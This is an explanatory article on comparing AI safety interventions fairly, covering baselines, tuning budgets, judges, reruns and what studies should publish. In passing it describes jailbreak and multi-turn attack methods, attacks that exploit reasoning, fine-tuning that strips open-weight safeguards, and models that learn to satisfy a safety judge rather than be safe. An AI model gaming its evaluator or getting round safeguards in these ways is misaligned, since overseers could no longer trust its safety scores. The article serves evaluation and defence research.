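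The code that extracts answers can matter as much as the format. Gringras found a bug in one answer extractor that had produced a false 48-point gap. The forum report also describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write.

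Some changes to a system unintentionally alter the format of benchmark questions. One of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has separate model calls work on them, and combines the results. It lowered the average safety score across four benchmarks by 7.3 points, but most of the separate calls never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. A safety intervention that paraphrases or splits incoming prompts could change a benchmark score in the same way, so a team testing one should check what text reaches the model.

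## Testing interventions against a shared baseline

One team can avoid most of these problems by testing every intervention itself, with the same target models, prompts, judge and number of attempts. Methods tried on the same model then share a baseline, so a difference between their final scores comes from the methods, the effort spent on each, or chance. HarmBench, released in 2024, applied this approach to jailbreaks, running 18 attacks on 32 models with a single judge. RobustBench had already used it for image classifiers, ranking defences by how many deliberately altered images the defended classifiers still labelled correctly.

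### Designing the comparison

The team should choose its target models before it sees any results, and those models should fail often enough without an intervention to leave room for improvement. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and ran most of the safety tests on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because attacks on them often succeed. In pilot runs, attacks on the strongest commercial models almost always failed, so tests on those models could have shown little difference between defences.

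The prompts, the judge and the exact version of each method also have to stay fixed. Different versions of a method can share a name. The original perplexity filter checks incoming prompts for suspicious text, but the version Hong and colleagues tested under that name scores the model's answers.

Every version of a model should be tested with the same number of attempts per prompt. Luo and Han measured how often models answered plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak. Vicuna gave at least one harmful answer to 58% of requests with five attempts at each, and to 98% with 80 attempts. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 7% to 11%. A mismatch in attempts would therefore distort a gain measured on Vicuna much more than one measured on GPT-4o.

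The team then measures the untreated model and uses the result as the baseline for every method. The team may need several runs to get a reliable baseline, though an error in it wouldn't change how the methods rank.

Each method should also get the same tuning budget, because tuning can decide whether a method works at all. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, give an example from a medical assistant. Their library, SafeTune, collects methods for repairing models that have lost some of their safety during fine-tuning on harmless data. The damaged assistant refused 57.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and answered 50.6% of a set of medical questions correctly. Task Arithmetic, which adds a safety adjustment directly to the model's weights, gave these results at two strengths:

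| Version | Harmful requests refused | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Task Arithmetic, full strength | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Task Arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 50.0% |

A team that tuned only its own method and ran a competing method at full strength could truthfully report that the competing method makes models less safe. An equal tuning budget could mean trying the same number of versions of each method or giving each the same computing time. The choice matters because Task Arithmetic takes about three seconds to apply, while other methods need hours of training.

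Finally, the team reports the starting and final failure rates, over-refusal and capability for every version. It measures capability separately because a small rise in over-refusal doesn't rule out a large loss of capability. Hong and colleagues tested back-translation, a defence that reconstructs each request from the model's first answer. On hosted models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.6% and raised refusals of harmless multiple-choice questions by only 5.3 points, but accuracy on those questions fell by 78.5 points.

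### A3 on four models

Zheng and colleagues followed much of this design when they compared ReSI with A3, the automated system that writes its own training prompts. They ran both on four models and tested all the versions with the same prompts, the same GPT-4o judge and the same sampling settings for each model. These are A3's results on the 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Target model | Untreated | After A3 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
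|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 85.15% | 20.35% | 64.80 points | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 35.15% | 1.70% | 33.45 points | 95% |
| Qwen | 11.05% | 4.55% | 6.50 points | 59% |
| Safin | 2.10% | 0.70% | 1.40 points | 67% |

A3's absolute reduction in failure rate is 46 times as large on Ministral as on Safin, although the method, prompts and judge are the same. Ministral improves the most but still has the worst final score, failing on one prompt in five after treatment. Safin failed on only 42 of 2,000 prompts before treatment and on 14 after.

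Relative reductions vary less, but they put the models in a different order. They also don't transfer well between models. Applying Ministral's relative reduction to DeepSeek predicts a final rate of 8.4%, about five times the true figure. Applying DeepSeek's to Ministral predicts 4.1%, when the true rate is 20.35%. Odds ratios are no more consistent, ranging from 2.6 on Qwen to 31 on DeepSeek. If one method's gain varies this much between models, two methods tested on different models can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

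### Comparing methods on the same model

Zheng and colleagues also ran MAGIC, their other comparator, on three of the models. They left out Safin because its training software doesn't support reinforcement learning. The table below adds two tests for Ministral and DeepSeek. X-Teaming is an automated attack that plans conversations of up to seven turns, tries up to ten plans for each harmful goal, and counts the worst answer it gets. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest that the model fully answered.

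| Model | Version | WildJailbreak failures | X-Teaming failures | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | Untreated | 85.15% | 100.00% | 96.0% |
| | A3 | 20.35% | 95.60% | 90.4% |
| | MAGIC | 8.85% | 78.62% | 83.6% |
| | ReSI | 2.60% | 27.67% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek | Untreated | 35.15% | 98.74% | 96.4% |
| | A3 | 1.70% | 57.23% | 92.4% |
| | MAGIC | 20.70% | 97.48% | 97.2% |
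| | ReSI | 0.70% | 37.74% | 98.4% |

Suppose one paper had reported only A3's result on Ministral and another only MAGIC's on Qwen. A3's reduction of 64.80 points would look six times as good as MAGIC's 10.65. But MAGIC has a lower final failure rate than A3 on WildJailbreak for both Ministral and Qwen, while A3 does much better on DeepSeek. A3's final failure rate averages 8.9% across the three models and MAGIC's averages 10.0%, so a ranking by average would put A3 first even though MAGIC does better on two of the three.

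MAGIC barely changed DeepSeek's X-Teaming failure rate, and DeepSeek's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, fell from 87.2% to 80.4%. MAGIC may not suit DeepSeek, or this training run may have gone badly. A second run with different settings might show which explanation is right.

MAGIC isn't clearly a better choice than A3 even on Ministral, where it is safer on both attack tests, because the share of harmless requests answered drops by 12.4 points with MAGIC and 5.6 with A3. ReSI is easier to recommend over A3 because, on Ministral, it fails less often on both attack tests and answers more harmless requests.

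### How much the ReSI comparison can support

Zheng and colleagues proposed ReSI and also ran the competing methods, but they report no tuning budget for A3 or MAGIC. In each of up to three rounds, ReSI ran short trials of different combinations of attacks and training methods, chose up to two for full training, and could revise each one several times. If A3 and MAGIC had fewer attempts, part of ReSI's lead comes from the extra tuning.

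The training recipes are another reason to suspect this for two of the models, DeepSeek and Safin. ReSI builds its recipes from existing methods, and for these two it used A3-style fine-tuning, so the comparison is between A3 and a version of A3's training method with different prompts, data mixtures and settings. On Safin, the WildJailbreak difference is 14 failures against 7, which could easily be chance. ReSI's lead of about 19 points on X-Teaming with DeepSeek is better evidence that the search was worth doing, but it doesn't show that ReSI found a different kind of training that works better than A3's.

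Some prompts used to choose between model versions in ReSI also appear in the final tests. The overlap is most serious for H-CoT, a set of 50 attacks that exploit a model's written reasoning. When a model's WildJailbreak failure rate was already below 5%, ReSI chose among its versions by their H-CoT results instead. The Qwen version it selected had an H-CoT failure rate of 4%, compared with 8% for a later stage of the same training, and the final results also give 4%. Zheng and colleagues say the H-CoT results are not independent evidence. The XSTest results have the same problem to a lesser degree, because only some of those prompts were used for selection. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because the WildJailbreak validation prompts were separate from the final ones.

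The judge's scores may also be biased towards ReSI. It grades answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a failure, so an answer with clearly prohibited content can still pass if it doesn't fully do what the user asked. In the reinforcement-learning stages for Qwen and Ministral, ReSI rewarded answers to harmful prompts that scored 3 or lower, apparently on the same scale. A model trained this way may learn what earns a low score from the judge as well as how to be safe.

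All the comparisons come from single runs. With 2,000 prompts, Ministral's 20.35% and 2.60% are too far apart for the choice of prompts to explain the difference. But a single run can't show how much each result would change if the team retrained the model. The results are good evidence that the ReSI versions are safer than the A3 versions Zheng and colleagues built, but weaker evidence that ReSI would be safer than a well-tuned A3 by as much.

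### Comparing different kinds of intervention

SafeTune covers a wider range of interventions. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, such as code or legal text, giving 16 model-domain pairs. They scored each model by its average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests, so a higher score is better here. Fine-tuning on code lowered the refusal rate by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B.

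They compared three repair methods in detail on four of the pairs. Task Arithmetic edits the weights of the damaged model. NPO trains the damaged model away from harmful answers. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, with a constraint that protects the model's safety.

| Model and domain | Damaged model | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
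| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Each method comes first in at least one row. Task Arithmetic's largest gain, 54.4 points, is in the last row, where it has the lowest final score of the three. It has the highest final score in the first row, with a gain of 19.2 points.

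SafeGrad also complicates the use of a shared baseline, because it never repairs the damaged model. In the last row, the original model refused 78.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. SafeGrad's gain is 10.9 points over that model but 75.4 points over the damaged one. The second figure is the relevant one for a developer about to fine-tune a model, since ordinary fine-tuning would produce the damaged model. SafeTune makes this comparison fair by pairing each such method with an ordinary fine-tuning run of the same length. A developer with only the finished model, and not the training data, can't use SafeGrad.

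NPO's 99.1% is 21 points above the original model's refusal rate. Some of that increase may be real improvement and some may be over-refusal. SafeTune measures over-refusal separately, so a developer should check that result before choosing NPO. The results also come from single runs with one fine-tuning recipe, and Seth and colleagues present them as illustrations, not as a ranking.

Hong and colleagues' evaluation covers defences against jailbreaks, most of them added around a model without retraining it. They tested nine defences on 11 models with up to 20 attacks, using the same 100 harmful requests and three judges. For four of the defences on the five open models, the primary judge gave these averages:

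| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 37.9% | 2.5% | −34.0 points |
| PrimeGuard | 37.9% | 6.9% | −4.0 points |
| SmoothLLM | 37.9% | 30.5% | +1.4 points |
| RPO | 37.9% | 41.2% | −1.8 points |

The output filter replaces answers that contain phrases from a banned list. PrimeGuard estimates how risky a request is and handles it accordingly. It lets slightly more attacks through than the filter but reduces accuracy far less. PrimeGuard's drop was larger on open-ended instructions, at about 10 to 12 points.

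RPO, which adds specially optimised safety text to each prompt, seems to make these models slightly less safe, but that result depends on the judge. Scores from the other two judges show small improvements of 0.8 and 2.0 points, the first of which is within the margin of error. The choice of attack matters much more. RPO lowered the success rate of two attacks by 36.2 points each and raised that of another by 25.5 points, so a team that tested it on one of the first two could honestly report a large gain. Luo and Han, who used different target models and a mostly different set of attacks, found that RPO reduced attack success by an average of 2.2% in relative terms. RPO therefore did little against a mixture of attacks in two independent evaluations.

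### Comparing methods at equal cost

Most interventions have a setting that controls their strength, such as a filter's threshold or the length of training, and a stronger setting usually means more over-refusal or less capability. Two methods at arbitrary settings may differ only because one has a stronger setting. A team can instead adjust them to have the same over-refusal or capability loss and compare their failure rates, or adjust them to have the same failure rate and compare their over-refusal or capability loss. For example, someone could train Ministral more gently with MAGIC until it answered 90.4% of the harmless requests, as it does with A3. MAGIC's WildJailbreak failure rate would probably rise above 8.85%, but nobody has checked whether it would stay below A3's 20.35%.

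How a study measures an intervention's side effects can determine the result of a comparison. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared two ways of controlling a model by changing its internal activations while it runs. The first uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many separate features, so that researchers can switch off the ones linked to a behaviour such as refusal. The second, dense steering, pushes the activations along a single direction. Supporters of the first method argue that it changes behaviour more precisely, with less disturbance to the rest of the model.

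To test this, Luo and colleagues mostly used both methods to remove refusals, which makes a model less safe but shows how well each method controls the behaviour. They also measured how much each method changed the activations, with smaller changes counting as better. They counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent, because a large enough change can make a model produce nonsense that a safety judge marks as unsafe.

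On Gemma-2-9B, sparse features looked more efficient than dense steering when both methods made the same total change. But the sparse method acted on one layer, while dense steering spread its change over all of them. When Luo and colleagues limited dense steering to the same layer, it produced coherent harmful answers more often than the sparse method at every size of change they compared, by up to 29 percentage points. A second judge confirmed the reversal.

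On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the sparse method kept a large lead, but only over dense steering across all layers. The Gemma-2-9B result gives good reason to doubt that lead until someone repeats the comparison on a single layer. When Luo and colleagues used the two methods to add refusals, dense steering preserved more of the model's capability. That result matters more than the efficiency results to a developer who wants a safer model, because users notice lost capability but not the size of a change to the activations.

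### Compute, overfitting and new models

Rerunning every method takes a lot of resources. Hong and colleagues' main experiment covered 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence and produced 166,200 answers, each scored by three judges. Luo and Han thought running all 19 of their attacks against every defence would take too many resources, so they chose five of different kinds that had worked well on undefended models. This selection could miss an attack that works well against a particular defence.

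A small fixed set of prompts can give precise averages if every method is tested on the same ones. With only 100 requests, Hong and colleagues found that GradSafe, which screens requests by their effect on the model's gradients, reduced attack success by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.2. They could detect this small effect because they compared matched answers and averaged over about 100 pairs of model and attack. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of prompts, but not in the models or attacks.

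Sharing the baseline also saves later teams work. Hong and colleagues released the models' answers, so a team with a new defence only has to test that defence under the same set-up and compare the results with the existing ones. This works best for open models, because companies can change hosted models at any time, and an old baseline score may no longer apply to the model the new defence is tested on.

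Developers may also tune for a popular shared test, or train on material much like it. ReSI trained on WildJailbreak's training prompts, so results on WildJailbreak's test prompts probably overstate how well it works. The treated Ministral failed on 2.60% of those test prompts but on 27.67% of X-Teaming's goals. Part of that difference must arise because X-Teaming is a stronger attack and makes many more attempts.

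Testing on new prompts partly guards against tuning a method to a particular test set. Luo and Han chose their recommended defences using one set of 100 harmful goals, then tested them again on 200 goals from HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the first set. An outside organisation could also keep the test prompts secret, but it would have to limit how often each team could submit a method, because a team that sees its score after every attempt can tune its method to a hidden test too.

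A ranking on one model may still fail on another, as the reversal between A3 and MAGIC shows. Some rankings do carry over. Luo and Han's second test also used two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Their three recommended combinations of defences had these average relative reductions in attack success:

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite |
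|---|---|---|---|
| Input guards, rewritten prompt, output guards | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Input guards, output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The order is the same in every column, although the top two are nearly tied on Gemini. The order may be stable because these combinations rely mainly on guards, separate models that block harmful text and work in much the same way whatever model they protect. A3 and MAGIC retrain the target model, so their results may depend more on how that model responds to training. Three combinations are too few to confirm this. For now, a developer choosing a training method should look for tests that report results separately for several models, and give most weight to the models closest to its own.

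Third-party tests remove the proposers' interest in the result, but they can introduce a different bias, because an outside team may know less about how to run a method and tune it badly. This may have happened when Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and got a lower score than the published one. The inventors could choose the settings for their own method, within the same budget for everyone, and the outside team could run the final test. That would take more coordination than either side working alone, and the inventors of an old method may have little reason to help.

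## Reanalysing published gains

Checking one published gain can take much less work than testing every intervention against a shared baseline. The quickest check is to compare the study's starting score with other reports for the same model and test, which takes minutes. Recalculating the gain from the model answers released with the study takes a little longer. Running the untreated and treated models again under one evaluation set-up also takes computing power, and repeating the study with small changes to its set-up takes several times as much.

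The best examples of the checks that take fewer resources come from research on mathematical reasoning, where teams train models with reinforcement learning and report how much the models' scores rise. These studies measure capability, not safety, so a higher score is better. The same checks apply to safety studies, because a starting accuracy that is too low inflates a gain just as a starting failure rate that is too high does.

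### Comparing starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, some of which reported surprising results, such as large gains from random rewards or from a single training example. Without rerunning the models, they compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or with a score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models under one set-up. Most of the seven papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than these sources did. In several cases, even the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score from these sources.

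The same comparison is possible for three papers that used MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained one model with several kinds of reward, including random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. The starting score comes from Graphcore Research's summary, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, and the final scores are that score plus the reported gains. The figures for training on one example come from *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique by the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes. The last two rows come from *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was not one of the seven papers. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured all the independent scores.

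| Model and training | Reported start | Independently measured start | Reported final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward for answer format only | 49.4% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random reward | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward for wrong answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward for correct answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training example | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
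| Qwen2.5-7B, random reward | 40.8% | 59.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward for correct answers | 40.8% | 59.7% | 71.0% |

If the independent scores are the right baselines, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 6.5 points, not the reported 21.4, and rewarding the answer format improved it by only 1.5. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse. The gain from training on one example is still large, at 21.9 points instead of 37.6.

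Chandak and colleagues suggest several ordinary reasons for the low starting scores. A team may have used a poor sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), cut answers off too early, or used software that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. Training could then raise the score just by teaching the model the test's format. A keyword judge could cause the same problem in a safety study.

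Some of the official figures came from few-shot tests, which put worked examples in the prompt, while some of the papers gave the model no examples. Chandak and colleagues accept that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. That makes few-shot prompting a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't show that a paper measured its own baseline incorrectly.

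### Would the trained model have scored higher too?

When Chandak and colleagues posted their critique on a forum, a commenter pointed out that a better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores as well. The evidence was equally consistent with the better set-up adding about 15 points to every score and with it helping only the untrained model. Telling which was right would require running both the trained and untrained models under the better set-up.

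Suppose that the better set-up would add x points to the score of the model trained on random rewards. The gain under that set-up would then be

(70.8 + x) − 64.3 = 6.5 + x

The gain is 6.5 points if x is zero, and the original 21.4 points if x is 14.9, the same as for the untrained model. Graphcore Research published a table of "adjusted" gains that subtracts about 15 points from each reported gain. This subtraction is correct only if x is zero.

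Chandak and colleagues replied that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models), so nobody else could run the test. They also narrowed their claim to say that if better settings alone can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. They agreed with the commenter's suggestion that the papers provided too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker claim than that the conclusions were probably wrong.

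The starting scores alone support that conclusion, but other results make it unlikely that x is as large as 14.9. If it were, the model trained on random rewards would score 85.7%, and the model rewarded for correct answers would score about 93%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested six other models trained from the same starting model, without random rewards. Only one scored above 85.7%, at 87.9%, and none reached 93%. This evidence is indirect because the training methods differed, but it suggests that part of the reported gain came from the low starting score.

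The commenter had also thought the 49% plausible because Qwen's developers reported 55.4% for the same model with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem version, and that two other papers reported MATH500 scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. But if the 500 problems are a random sample, the score on them should usually be within about 4 points of the full-test score. The gap between 55.4% and 64.3% is 9 points, so the set-up probably accounts for some of it. The published scores of 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8% agree closely, but a different reasonable set-up might produce a different score.

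*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward paper, reports that this model is sensitive to its prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's performance by 19.4%, more than any existing prompt tested. If that means percentage points on top of 49.4%, the untrained model reached 68.8%, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar effect but couldn't fully reproduce its size.

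The same objection applies to study A, the invented example whose starting failure rate fell from 60% to 30% when someone remeasured it. Its absolute reduction shrank to 10 points only because the treated model's rate stayed at 20%. If the sounder method had also halved that rate, to 10%, the absolute reduction would be 20 points and the relative reduction would still be 67%. So a reader who finds a suspicious starting score has good reason to distrust the reported gain, but can't calculate the correct one.

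### Recalculating from released outputs

If a study releases every answer from both versions of the model, anyone can count the failures again or apply a different judge without running either model. Readers can sometimes check a result from the published totals alone. For example, the swapped percentages in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are apparent from the counts printed with them.

MATH500 has 500 problems, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. Wu and colleagues report 57.5%, which would be 287.5 correct answers, and they mention averaging several runs only for two other tests. The explanation is probably harmless, such as an average of two runs, and half a problem doesn't affect their conclusions. In another study, the same arithmetic could reveal that some prompts were missing from one of the two tests being compared.

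Results for individual prompts can also make the estimate of a gain more precise. Suppose a model fails on 60 of 200 prompts before an intervention and on 46 afterwards, a reduction of 7 points. Someone who has only these totals must treat the two results as separate samples, which gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 16 points, so the intervention may have done nothing. If the individual results showed that 18 prompts changed from failure to success and 4 changed the other way, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 11.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that the intervention helped on prompts like these. The second interval is narrower because most prompts gave the same result both times, and differences in their difficulty no longer add to the uncertainty.

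Recalculating a study's results can't correct a bad set-up. For example, released answers might show that a length limit cut many of them off, but not what the model would have written with a higher limit.

### Running both models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues reran dozens of published models on six mathematics tests, using the same type of hardware and the same testing software throughout. They tuned the temperature separately for each model so that none lost points because of an unsuitable setting. They tested each model ten times on the three smallest tests and three times on the others. To decide whether training had helped, they averaged each model's results on each problem and compared them with the starting model's results on the same problem.

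Four of the models came from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, a test of 30 competition problems.

| Trained model | Reported score | Score when rerun | Gain when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 1.0 point |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | 7.6 points |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | 3.3 points |

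Every trained model scored lower in the rerun than its developers had reported. The forum commenter had suggested that a better set-up might raise the trained model's score, but a rerun can also lower it. OpenRS3 did not improve significantly on any of the six tests, while DeepScaleR and FastCuRL did on several.

Reinforcement learning produced better results on models that had not already learned to reason from another model's worked solutions. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, so some of the gain remains when the original and trained models run under the same set-up. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%, so a developer could have got a higher score by using that instead.

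Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that gains on AIME 2024 often failed to carry over to AIME 2025. LIMR, one of the three methods, raised the score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 test but scored 7.8% on the 2025 test, slightly below the starting model's 8.7%. They take this as a sign of overfitting. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions carried over better. OpenThinker, for example, improved on its starting model by 18.2 points on the 2024 test and 18.7 on the 2025 test.

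Rerun scores are also noisy. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME, and the small DeepSeek model's score typically varied by about 6 points from run to run. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 2 points, and averaging 30 to about 1. Hochlehnert and colleagues set a minimum standard of ten runs in the first version of their paper, in April 2025, and raised it to 30 in the published version. They still used ten themselves to limit the cost.

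Scores still varied when the researchers tried to keep everything the same. One model scored 7.3% on their own computers and 11.3% on rented ones with the same type of processor and the same packaged software. Another ranged from 19.3% to 23.0% in consecutive tests on identical hardware. On a test this small, a score 3 points below the published one does not show that the published score is wrong. OpenRS3's 17-point drop is much too large to attribute to this variation.

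### When almost any training seems to help

Rerunning both models shows whether a gain is real under a given set-up, but not what caused it. *Mirage or Method?* offers a possible explanation for why some models improve even with random rewards. In it, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several kinds of reward and tested them on mathematics and logic. They found that random and incorrect rewards helped mainly when the model was already good at the task.

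They measured this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A high pass@k means that the model can solve many of the problems if it gets enough attempts, even if a single answer is often wrong.

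On MATH500, Qwen had a high pass@k, and random rewards raised its score from 40.8% to 57.5%. Llama was weaker at mathematics, and random rewards lowered its score from 32.5% to 26.8%. Rewards for correct answers raised both models' scores. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve at first, rewards for correct answers raised its score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it only to 10.2%.

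Other researchers had proposed that Qwen improved because it had seen the test problems before, and there is evidence that it had. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But random rewards also helped both models on problems about newly defined operations, where neither could complete any of the text. The effect therefore does not require a model to have seen the problems, although this may still contribute on MATH500.

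Wu and colleagues' explanation doesn't rule out a problem with the baseline. Qwen scored 57.5% after training on random rewards, which is lower than the 59.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without training. A model that can solve the problems but loses points on format would also have a high pass@k and a low starting score, and almost any training might correct the format. The comparison between rewards is more reliable because it doesn't use the starting score. Qwen scored 13.5 points higher with correct rewards than with random ones in the same study and set-up.

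Safety researchers could use a similar control by training another copy of the model with shuffled safety labels. This would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the training. A model that refuses most harmful requests under its recommended settings might appear to benefit from almost any safety training if the team tested it under worse settings.

### Changing the set-up slightly

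A safety result may hold up in an exact rerun but disappear when someone changes a minor detail. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem in two published safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. People can remove ordinary safety training from these models by fine-tuning them. RepNoise is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after such fine-tuning, and TAR is meant to stop it from regaining dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

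Qi and colleagues tested the models that the original teams had released, mostly with the kinds of attack that those teams claimed their models resisted. They repeated the attacks with different random seeds, used another implementation of the same attack, and made small changes to its settings. They also changed how they put questions to the models and read the answers, and tested for side effects on a wider range of tasks.

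Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published RepNoise figures with randomness switched off, as in the original code. But when they ran the same attacks five times with different random seeds, the most successful runs often left the protected model almost as unsafe as one without the safeguard. The originally reported results fell within the range of these reruns. A widely used implementation of the attack generally succeeded more consistently than the original teams' code.

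The results of the knowledge test also depended on its set-up. An early version of TAR appeared to do no better than random guessing, but it did much better when Qi and colleagues changed the question format and read its full answers. An updated version fixed this problem but was too cautious about harmless biology questions. TAR also reduced performance on some ordinary tasks that the original study had not tested.

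Both original teams' claims could be too strong even if their arithmetic was correct. Suppose an attack breaks a safeguard in 30% of runs. A team that runs the attack once has a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, and if the code has no randomness, repeating the run will give the same result. The chance that the safeguard holds in all of five independent runs is about 17%. An attacker with a copy of the model can keep trying, so a single successful defence is weak evidence that the safeguard will last.

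Averages can hide the same weakness. TAR's main results gave the mean over 28 attacks, most of which were variations on one approach. The mean helps estimate how a safeguard performs in a typical case, such as when a user fine-tunes a model without trying to make it unsafe. The worst result matters more against a deliberate attacker, who can choose the method that works.

A reanalysis can also be unfair if the team tries many changes and reports only the one that breaks the safeguard. The team should say how many changes it tried and run the unprotected model under the same changes, as Qi and colleagues did for RepNoise. Their results are strong evidence against broad claims that these versions of the safeguards were durable. They don't show that the safeguards are useless, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make some attacks require more resources.

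One bad result among many is less serious for an intervention that isn't meant to resist attackers, such as training against sycophancy, but the spread of results still matters. If reasonable changes to the set-up make the gain vary from 5 to 20 points, a 3-point lead is not a good reason to choose one intervention over another.

### What a study has to publish

Qi and colleagues could test the safeguards because both teams had released their models. Chandak and colleagues could only compare published scores, and they ask researchers to release checkpoints and the model's answer to each prompt with future papers. A safety team should release the answers from both the untreated and treated models, with the judge's verdict on each. This usually takes little effort, since the team already has the files, and it lets others recalculate the results in full.

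Releasing checkpoints lets others rerun the test, including with new prompts. The untreated model needs to be available too, because a treated checkpoint alone can't show a gain. If the intervention is a filter or a system prompt, the team should publish the code or text instead. If a hosted model later changes, its saved answers may be the only way to check the result.

A team should publish the settings for its whole evaluation, including the length limit and the judge's version and instructions. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend publishing the code and hardware details, and they released their own software as a package others can run. The team should list the settings separately for the untreated and treated models, even when the settings are supposed to be identical, so that readers can spot a mismatch.

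Studies also need to report results from both before and after the intervention. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI urge AI companies to do this for their safety measures, having found that most then reported only one of the two. They argue that a model may appear safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, in which case its low failure rate is weak evidence that the same safeguards would work on a more capable model.

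Bowen and colleagues faced this problem in their own tests of four commercial models. They had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate what the models knew. They then turned the questions into dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge, so it may have known less of the dangerous information.

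A knowledge score from before the safeguards and a compliance rate from afterwards measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a gain. To make the gain checkable, a company would also have to measure compliance before adding the safeguards, using the same requests and judge.

Some of this material is too dangerous to publish in full. Answers to requests about weapons, or a capable model without safeguards, could help someone build a weapon. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government AI security institutes access to unsafeguarded models under strict security. A company could also publish an identifier and the judge's verdict for each dangerous prompt, and let approved reviewers read the answers. Outsiders could then recalculate the totals and compare results prompt by prompt, but they would have to trust the reviewers on whether the verdicts were right.

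## Comparing two studies statistically when no shared test exists

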